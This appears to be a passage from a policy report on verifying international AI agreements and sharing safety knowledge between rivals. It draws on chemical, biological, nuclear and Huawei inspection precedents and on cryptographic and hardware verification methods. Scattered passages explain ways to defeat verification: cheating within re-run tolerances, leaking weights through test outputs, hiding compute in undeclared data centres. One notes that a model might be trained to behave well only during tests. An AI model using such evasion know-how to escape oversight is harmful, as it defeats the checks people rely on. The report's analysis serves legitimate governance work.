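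The best documented breach of confidentiality concerned an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, rather than a company. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors, both of whom had signed secrecy agreements, had disclosed secret information about the alleged attack. To get his own engineering study of two gas cylinders, one of them gave university professors a USB drive. He said it held only public material, but it included files in the OPCW's highest category of secrecy. His assessment later appeared on a website, although the investigators could not establish who had sent it.

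In 2018, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car, and expelled them. Hackers were still targeting the organization's staff with sophisticated attacks in 2024. The OPCW reported that member governments mishandled confidential information 10 times that year, down from 25 in 2023.

This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of inspections. A company may never discover that it has lost a secret, or may prefer not to announce it. Most inspections are also fairly light. Inspectors analysed samples in only six of the 200 they carried out in 2024, and 108 of the 200 ended with a recommendation to add information to a declaration. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, since the treaty took effect, so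 the rules for these inspections have protected secrets only in exercises. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records that experts discussing such inspections in 2002 had to draw on British trials.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol under which governments would declare relevant laboratories and factories every year, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

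The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and refused to continue negotiating such an agreement (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*). The talks then collapsed. Ambassador Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, 2001).

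Drug companies had more to lose from a visit than most chemical companies. A drug maker may spend years improving the microbe that produces its medicine, and a visitor who took a few cells on a swab could grow a working copy. PhRMA, the US trade association for drug companies, also worried about expensive regulations and damage to the companies' reputations, since customers might avoid a company under investigation even if inspectors found nothing.

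PhRMA accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but resisted routine visits. The industry also wanted a "green light" rule, under which an investigation could begin only if three-quarters of the governments on the protocol's council voted for it. Other countries preferred a "red light" rule, under which an investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters voted to stop it. On a council of 40, any 11 governments could have blocked an investigation under the green-light rule or ensured one under the red-light rule.

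In 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain. The State Department handled the visit badly, which made drug companies warier of international inspections.

Trial visits elsewhere had gone better. During the 1990s, Canada and the Netherlands, and later Britain and Brazil, tried out inspections at vaccine or other biological plants, and generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. But the hosts were cooperative and had no violations to conceal, so the visits tested whether a host could protect its secrets more than whether inspectors could catch a host that was cheating.

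#### How far trade secrets explain the failure

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but the government did have other motives. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out secret research on defences against biological weapons, and inspectors might have exposed that research. In September 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

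US officials also doubted that the methods used for chemical weapons would work in biology. Mahley later said one US concern was that so many people saw the chemical treaty as a model, according to Dando and Whitby (2025). Chemical inspectors can look for a listed substance, but a fermenter can grow a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and thorough cleaning may leave little trace. Biological inspectors would need to see more of a company's work to be as confident in their findings.

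Trade secrets still contributed indirectly to the US rejection of the protocol. Managed access limits what inspectors can find by letting the host hide some things, so the industry's demands for it gave officials another reason to call the protocol ineffective. But a protocol that satisfied every drug company would probably still have faced opposition from the Defense Department and the CIA. Critics such as Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, considered the rejection a "huge mistake".

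### Uranium enrichment plants

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI, because the owner's secrets are dangerous as well as valuable. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to increase the share of uranium-235, the type that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is usually enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 for reactor fuel and about 90 per cent for bombs, and the same machines can do both. Inspectors have to check what a plant produces without learning how to build centrifuges, since an inspector who learnt that could help another country make a bomb.

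Six countries with an interest in the technology worked out a solution between 1980 and 1983 in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, together with inspectors from the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. The countries were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany.

Inspectors do much of their work outside the halls where the centrifuges run. They weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave the plant and measure their contents. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, containing 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant makes fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 and leaves waste with 0.25 per cent, about 123 kilograms of fuel and 877 kilograms of waste should come out. Together they should contain the same 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If they contain less, some is missing. Inspectors can do this calculation without knowing how fast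 the centrifuges spin or what they are made of.

This accounting cannot detect uranium that the operator secretly brings in and takes out again, so inspectors may also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. The operator has up to two hours to cover sensitive equipment before letting them in, which is too little time to hide pipes that were rearranged to make bomb material. Inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes to the pipework and take measurements, while the centrifuges stay inside closed casings.

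The IAEA's legal agreements support this arrangement. Its additional agreement with Britain refers to the need to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" (UK government, 2024).

#### Machines that the host may not open

Owners of the technology take similar precautions with their customers. Under the "black box" terms for the plants in France and the United States, the European manufacturer, Enrichment Technology, assembles and installs the sealed machines, and the plant's operator connects them to uranium and power. The centrifuges run for years without repair, so the operator has little reason to open them. The governments involved have backed these terms with treaties, so a French or US attempt to copy a machine would breach the contract and cause a dispute between states.

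Black-box supply works partly because a centrifuge is hard to copy even after opening one. An engineer would still have to obtain special metals or carbon fibre and learn to make rotors that can withstand the high speed. China bought Russian centrifuges in the 1990s and now makes its own, although outsiders do not know how much the Russian machines helped. A foreign host that opened an AI model's file would already have a working copy and would not have to manufacture anything.

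#### A. Q. Khan

The best-known leak of centrifuge technology came through a contractor. In May 1972, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, a Dutch company that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a uranium enrichment group owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Within a week he had visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that the centrifuge building there had a snack shop, that people without full clearance regularly passed through, and that nobody worried when Khan walked around with a notebook.

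Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and led the development of its centrifuges, which produced material for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge technology later spread to Iran and apparently to Libya and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. A Dutch court convicted Khan, but a higher court overturned the verdict. A government inquiry could not prove beyond dispute that he had deliberately taken secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, which accuses the government of playing the affair down. If the Dutch state could not prove deliberate theft in a case this serious on its own territory, an AI developer may find it hard to prove what a former inspector told a competitor.

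Khan's case suggests that inspectors add to a risk that companies already run with their own staff and suppliers. If 500 employees and contractors can reach a model's weights, admitting six inspectors raises that number by 1.2 per cent. The risk could rise by more than that if the inspectors' governments put pressure on them, or by less if they are supervised more closely than the employees. In either case, a developer that hires contractors freely but refuses all inspectors is not mainly protecting itself against theft.

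### Huawei's source code

The UK tried a different kind of inspection with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. From 2010, specialists with British security clearance examined the company's products and source code at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report*, 2021), so its code stayed in a building it controlled. A board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work and published a report each year.

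The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Closer examination then made the board less confident. Li and Soo reported that by 2019 it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

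One difficulty was matching the source code that reviewers had read with the equipment in British networks. The manufacturer turns source code into a program the equipment can run, and reviewers can repeat this step and compare the results. If the programs differ, reviewers cannot tell whether the manufacturer used the code they read or added something. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the board's demand that the centre be able to show this match routinely. The board also found that Huawei did not sufficiently control important software from other companies.

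The specialists found that Huawei's engineering was poor, but they did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). They could not rule out hidden weaknesses in the equipment, or determine what Huawei would do if the Chinese government gave it an order. In July 2020, the British government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions had disrupted the company's supply of chips.

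The centre's published reports contain complaints about Huawei's engineering but none about leaks of its code. Inspection hurt Huawei mainly through bad publicity, which is also one reason AI developers hesitate to admit auditors.

### What differs for AI

A chemical company's process depends on equipment, suppliers and experienced staff, so an inspector who stole a document would have only part of it. A model's weights are the complete product, and they would fit on a drive as easy to carry as the one the OPCW inspector gave the professors.

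AI inspectors can work on the developer's own computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. The developer can then block external drives and limit how quickly data leave the building. At 10 kilobytes a second, which is enough for written questions and answers, copying a model as large as Kimi K3 would take almost five years. A visitor to a vaccine factory can steal a sample by hiding a swab in a pocket, but an evaluator working under these conditions would have to defeat the developer's security to steal a model.

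Know-how is harder to protect from an inspector because the inspector can remember it after leaving. An inspector might learn from a training log that the developer abandoned one costly method and got better results from another. Hearing just that could save a competitor months of work. The OPCW forbids inspectors to write down what they see by chance, but this doesn't stop them from remembering it.

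How much of a developer's know-how an AI inspector needs to see depends on the question. To find out whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, evaluators can ask it and study the answers, much as a chemical inspector tests a sample, while the developer keeps its training methods secret. To find out whether the developer trained the model to behave well only during tests, evaluators may need the training records, which contain some of the company's most valuable knowledge. Such inspections are closer to what the biological weapons protocol would have required, and developers are likely to resist them for similar reasons.

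AI inspectors would also be harder to recruit. The OPCW can hire chemists from industry, universities and armed forces in its 193 member countries, and in 2024 it gave 11 new inspectors 12 weeks of training. Far fewer people know how to train a frontier AI model, and most of them work for frontier developers, which can pay much more than an international organisation. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be lenient with it, and those who later join its competitor take the first company's know-how with them.

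Barring inspectors from joining a competitor for a year or two after an inspection would reduce this problem, but few experts would accept the ban unless somebody paid them during it. Objections to inspectors' nationality could shrink the pool of candidates further. Members of the OPCW can reject individual inspectors in advance, and if the United States and China did the same with each other's nationals, an AI inspectorate would have to recruit much of its staff from countries that have trained few frontier models. It could train these recruits by letting them work on older models first, where a leak would do less harm.

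## Can compliance be verified without revealing the model?

Researchers have looked for ways to check a developer's claims by calculation without showing the inspector the secret files, so that the inspector cannot take the developer's training methods to a competitor. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of governments or companies.

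### Claims a government might have to prove

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the largest training runs and to test every powerful model before its release. Each would want evidence for three claims:

- No training run used more computing than the agreed limit.
- The model now in use is the one that took the required test.
- Nobody carried out a run that is missing from the records.

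A developer can support the claims about the limit and the test with records of its own work. Unreported runs are a harder problem, because even a perfect record of the reported runs cannot show that there were no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, between declared and undeclared computing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the facts that would be useful for a treaty halting or limiting AI development: where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

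*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models, but smaller training runs are easier to hide.

### Commitments

Most of the techniques begin with a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs a file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can in practice work back from the string to the file or find a second file that produces it. Later, an inspector or a program that both sides trust can apply the same formula to the file and confirm that the developer has not altered it.

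A cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from data such as a model's weights. If the tested weights and the weights on the company's servers give the same string, the company is running the model that was tested. However, a developer can commit to a false training record as easily as to a true one, so somebody still has to check the record's contents.

### Re-running parts of a training run

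Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a training record without showing it to the inspectors. Training is a long series of small updates. The weights before an update, the data and the settings almost completely determine the weights after it, so anyone who has all of these can repeat a stretch of the run and see whether it leads to the recorded result. The procedure has six steps:

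1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it briefly, copies the part of the model in its memory and logs a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, with the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the weights, and gives the inspectors hashes of that record.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the logged hashes.
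4. The developer loads the real record into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes, repeats some randomly chosen segments of the training and compares the results.
6. A program on the cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by adding up its computing, and reports only the answer.

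#### The chance of finding a false segment

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but repeating a sample of its segments may be enough. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *k* segments at random, each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

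If 1 per cent of the segments in the record of a run are false, inspectors who repeat 300 segments at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. In a record of 100,000 segments, that means repeating only 0.3 per cent of the run. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

The calculation assumes that:

- the developer commits to the record before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose
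- a check always exposes a false segment (if half of them passed, 300 checks would give a chance of only 78 per cent)
- the record covers all the hardware, since no number of checks on it will reveal a secret run on other chips.

The assumption that every check works is doubtful at present. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating the same training gives different results and inspectors have to accept near matches. A developer can try to cheat within that tolerance. Shavit acknowledges that researchers had already produced fake records that passed an earlier version of the test for proving that a company had trained a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, still rated proof of training as needing research and development. Inspectors have one advantage, because they can keep some of their tests secret until the developer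 has committed to its record.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to check chips. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an NVIDIA H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The latest count in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, though it would still be manageable.

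Inspectors can re-run a model's answers as well as its training. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it writes. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. In the paper's tests, it always correctly identified whether the claimed model had produced the text. The checker needs a copy of the model, so a secret model would have to be checked in something like the trusted cluster.

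### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave hides data from the machine's operator, so two parties can use their secrets together on one machine. The enclave first issues a report containing hashes of the software it is running, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks the signature and the hashes before releasing the decryption key for its own files. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and nothing but the agreed results leaves the enclave.

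Google DeepMind tried this on one of its own models in 2026, in a pilot announced that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests. The evaluation organisation AVERI used unpublished questions from the industry body MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights. Google could not see the questions or the answers, so the evaluators did not have to rely on its promise not to train on the questions.

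OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier, much more modest trial on H100 chips with staff from Anthropic and the British institute, who used an open model instead of one of Anthropic's own. Moving from that to a commercial model is real progress. The American testing body CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and its test ran in Google's own cloud, between parties that wanted it to succeed.

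Rival governments would have less reason to trust the hardware. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally believe an attacker with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. If the chip came from NVIDIA, China would have to take an American company's word that the chip had no back door. Vulnerability to physical attack also limits how far an enclave could protect weights held by a licensed host abroad.

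A dishonest evaluator could also write a test program that hides pieces of the weights in its results. The developer can reduce this risk by reviewing the program first or by limiting the output, for example to "pass" or "fail", which reveals very little.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the model behind a published hash gave a certain answer to a certain question. Checking the proof takes only mathematics, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

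In rough outline, the developer in many of these systems writes every step of the calculation as equations and commits to all the numbers in them. Certain polynomials built from those numbers are equal exactly when every step is correct. The checker picks a random point and asks for the polynomials' values there. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker chooses among 2 billion points, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 2 million chance of passing. The developer mixes random numbers into the values it discloses so that those values reveal nothing about the weights.

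#### Proving a model's answers

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. Part of the difference arises because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. By Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as the earlier system per weight and per token.

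Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights. It has handled a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses only 16 billion, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, though, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, which follows a passage of 1,024 tokens.

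A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, which is too slow for every answer of a busy service. Sampling would help here too. The developer would commit to all its answers, and the inspectors would then pick one in 10,000 for it to prove. This would add at most about 0.5 per cent to the computing time. If the developer had secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 such proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

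The developer would also have to change the model it sells, because these proofs need whole-number arithmetic and models normally calculate with rounded decimals. The whole-number version of Sable's main test model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the change may matter little to most users.

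Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to the model's internal activity and then reveals a small part of it. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. But the method relies on an assumption about how models differ, and the checker sees some of the activity.

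#### Proving test results and training

The same mathematics can be used to prove a model's test score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed model achieved. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the questions. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the benchmarked operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

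A proof of this kind does not show how the developer trained the model or how much computing the training used. Proving a whole training run still takes far too much computation, because every update adds to the proof. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes per update for a small image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced this to between 17 and 31 seconds, but only for a light form of further training that changes a small part of a model. At that speed, 10,000 updates would take two to four days to prove. For now, claims about the computing used to train a frontier model have to be checked by re-running the training or measuring the hardware.

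### Monitoring chips and network traffic

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange updates, so a secret run would produce traffic that matched nothing in the records. Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as electricity use, so that inspectors could estimate the total amount of computing.

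Suppose inspectors estimate from sensor data that 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion operations a second for 30 days, a total of about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer's records account for only 9 × 10²⁴, it has to explain the remaining 10²⁴, which might be failed experiments or a forbidden run. This check works only if the estimate is accurate. With a margin of error of 10 per cent, the inspectors could not tell whether those remaining operations had happened. Baker and colleagues list better estimates among the unsolved problems.

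Tapping the cables also creates a risk for the developer, because the traffic may include the model's weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records fingerprints of all traffic into and out of a group of chips, for inspectors to check later. Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments jointly build a neutral data centre, where programs could compare the real data with such fingerprints without showing the data to either government. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not detect undeclared chips.

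Chips could instead log their own activity, which would give the most detail. Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years. Manufacturers would have to design the features, convince suspicious governments that nothing else had been added, and wait for the new chips to replace a meaningful share of the old ones.

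### What is ready now

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether governments could verify them in 2025 and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
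| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Knowledge and chips matter most for a duty to share, and Harack and colleagues expect five years of work on verification tools to bring only marginal improvements there. A supplier can confirm that the goods arrived, but it cannot be sure what the recipient will do with them later. Better tools would help much more with regulating data centres, provided governments pay for the equipment and let rivals inspect it.

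Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They expect that a determined state could get round the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Both reviews date from July 2025, before Google's enclave pilot and the faster proofs of 2026. Those advances help to verify what a model does, but most of the work on verifying training remains to be done.

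### Hidden computing and unreported methods

Sceptics point out that all these techniques check only hardware that inspectors already know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

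Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. This works reliably for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If the owner deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to hide.

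A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, enough to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Hidden sites are therefore a serious problem for any treaty meant to stop a rival from training such a model in secret. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need many more chips, a great deal of electricity and a staff that can keep quiet. The problem may also shrink over time, because governments could track new chips from the few factories that make them while the hidden chips age.

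Unreported training methods can weaken a limit on computing even if every chip is on the register. A developer that halved the computing it needed could obey a limit of 10²⁵ operations and still train a model that would once have needed 2 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would confirm that the record was accurate but not learn what made the run so effective, because the trusted cluster is designed to keep the developer's methods from them. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.

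*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on the research itself, and warns that such work could also show people how to evade those limits. Testing finished models is a partial answer, because the tests measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it, but they can't cover models that nobody has declared.

Many buyers of AI need to verify less than rival powers do. A regulator in Kenya, for example, may only want to know whether the model used in the country's hospitals is the one that passed a safety test. A commitment combined with an enclave report or a zero-knowledge proof could show this, even if somebody has hidden a data centre in another country.

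## Can safety knowledge be shared without sharing capability?

Verification can show a government that a foreign model passed its tests, but it does not help anyone build a safer model. That requires developers to share what they know about making models safe. If they can do this without revealing what makes their models powerful, they would lose little by sharing, and even rival governments might allow it. Otherwise, the objections to sharing know-how also apply to safety knowledge.

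### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from exploding until somebody enters the right code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States shared basic designs, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

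The US government refused a later request from Chinese weapons scientists, who asked for help with such locks in the 1990s. By then American engineers were building the locks deep inside the weapon, so explaining a lock could have revealed something about the warhead around it. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The help included training, helicopters and detection equipment, but not the locks. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

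Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that much of why some of these attempts succeeded and others failed depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple device by describing the principle and leaving the other side's engineers to work out the rest. With a complex one, engineers from both countries have to work together, perhaps for years, and may give away secrets. Governments are more willing to accept that risk if the scientists already know and trust one another, as American and Russian weapons scientists came to do in the 1990s while securing Russian nuclear material.

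Such relationships break easily. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that when nuclear cooperation with China began, the United States was ahead in every area and China was eager to learn. Such an imbalance can make even safety assistance look like a gift of technology. American accusations of Chinese spying ended the laboratories' joint programme in the late 1990s. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both sides still meet at the centre.

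By Ding's reasoning, an AI safety method is easiest to share if a rival can use it after reading a short description. A developer can describe a new jailbreak in a page, but teaching a rival to train a model that resists it may take months of joint work and would probably reveal a good deal about how the developer trains its own models.

### Which safety knowledge makes models stronger

| Safety knowledge | How it helps the recipient | What else it could reveal |
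|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The recipient can look for the same fault in its own systems | Usually little, although a detailed report may show criminals how to repeat an attack |
| Test methods | It can run the same checks on its own models | Weapons secrets in some questions, and techniques that improve a model's performance |
| Evaluation results | It can judge whether a model is safe to use | Which abilities are within reach, and which model an attacker should choose |
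| Safeguard designs | It can build better filters and monitors | How to get round them |
| Training methods | It can make the model itself behave better | How to make a more useful model |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most helpful to a competitor, but how much a test reveals depends on what it measures. Checking whether a model insults its users reveals almost nothing, while a test of whether it can help design a nerve agent may contain information that a government would never publish.

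Test methods can also improve a model directly. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, because otherwise they might miss a dangerous ability. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised one model's score on an arithmetic test from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Bucknall and colleagues give this instruction as an example of a technique useful both for testing a model and for making it more capable.

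#### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make better products. People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict how highly people would rate any answer, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were interested in the method because nobody could write a precise formula for good behaviour. In 2017 they used about 900 human choices to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

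OpenAI later applied RLHF to its language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models trained with RLHF also made up fewer facts. RLHF mostly brought out abilities the models already had, but it helped turn them into ChatGPT.

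If a government had shared RLHF with a rival country as safety research, it would also have helped that country's companies sell more, which would have given them a commercial reason to use it. A safeguard that only adds costs is easier to share because it offers no competitive advantage, but the recipient may leave it switched off. For example, Anthropic's filter against the Fable 5 jailbreak blocked more harmless requests from programmers, and a competitor might prefer to keep those customers happy. The methods that rivals would adopt most readily are therefore often the ones a developer least wants to share.

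### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judge that shared protocols and research on verification carry less risk than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

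Protocols are fairly safe to share because they mostly record what all sides already know. Two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a developer should do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They could even write a common standard for protecting model weights. Countries have long worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

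Verification research is more technical, but it usually concerns how to confirm claims about a model, not how to improve it. A rival could still try to build a weakness into verification tools so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also point out that designing a monitoring device may require details of the chips it monitors, which favours devices that work with any chip.

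Countries can share software for running safety tests more easily than they can share a computing centre or run joint evaluations. Britain's safety institute has released its testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's has released Moonshot. A shared computing centre is riskier because researchers could use it to train harmful models as well as to study safety. Joint evaluations may require weapons knowledge or privileged access to a model.

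Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a low-risk topic may not be a valuable one. A shared definition of an incident reveals no secrets, partly because it doesn't explain how to build a safer model. It is still useful because officials cannot easily compare incident reports from countries that count different things.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It draws on the history of the nuclear locks to argue that the United States may want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, but suggests that avoiding technical cooperation with China may be safer. It favors discussing topics such as risk management and incident reporting. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out most joint work on verification, although neither government is likely to trust a monitoring device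 designed only by the other's engineers. Publishing the research would avoid some of the difficulty, since US export controls do not cover published information.

### What companies tell each other

The main arrangement between companies is run by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information voluntarily, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. It covers:

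- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or operate without human control.

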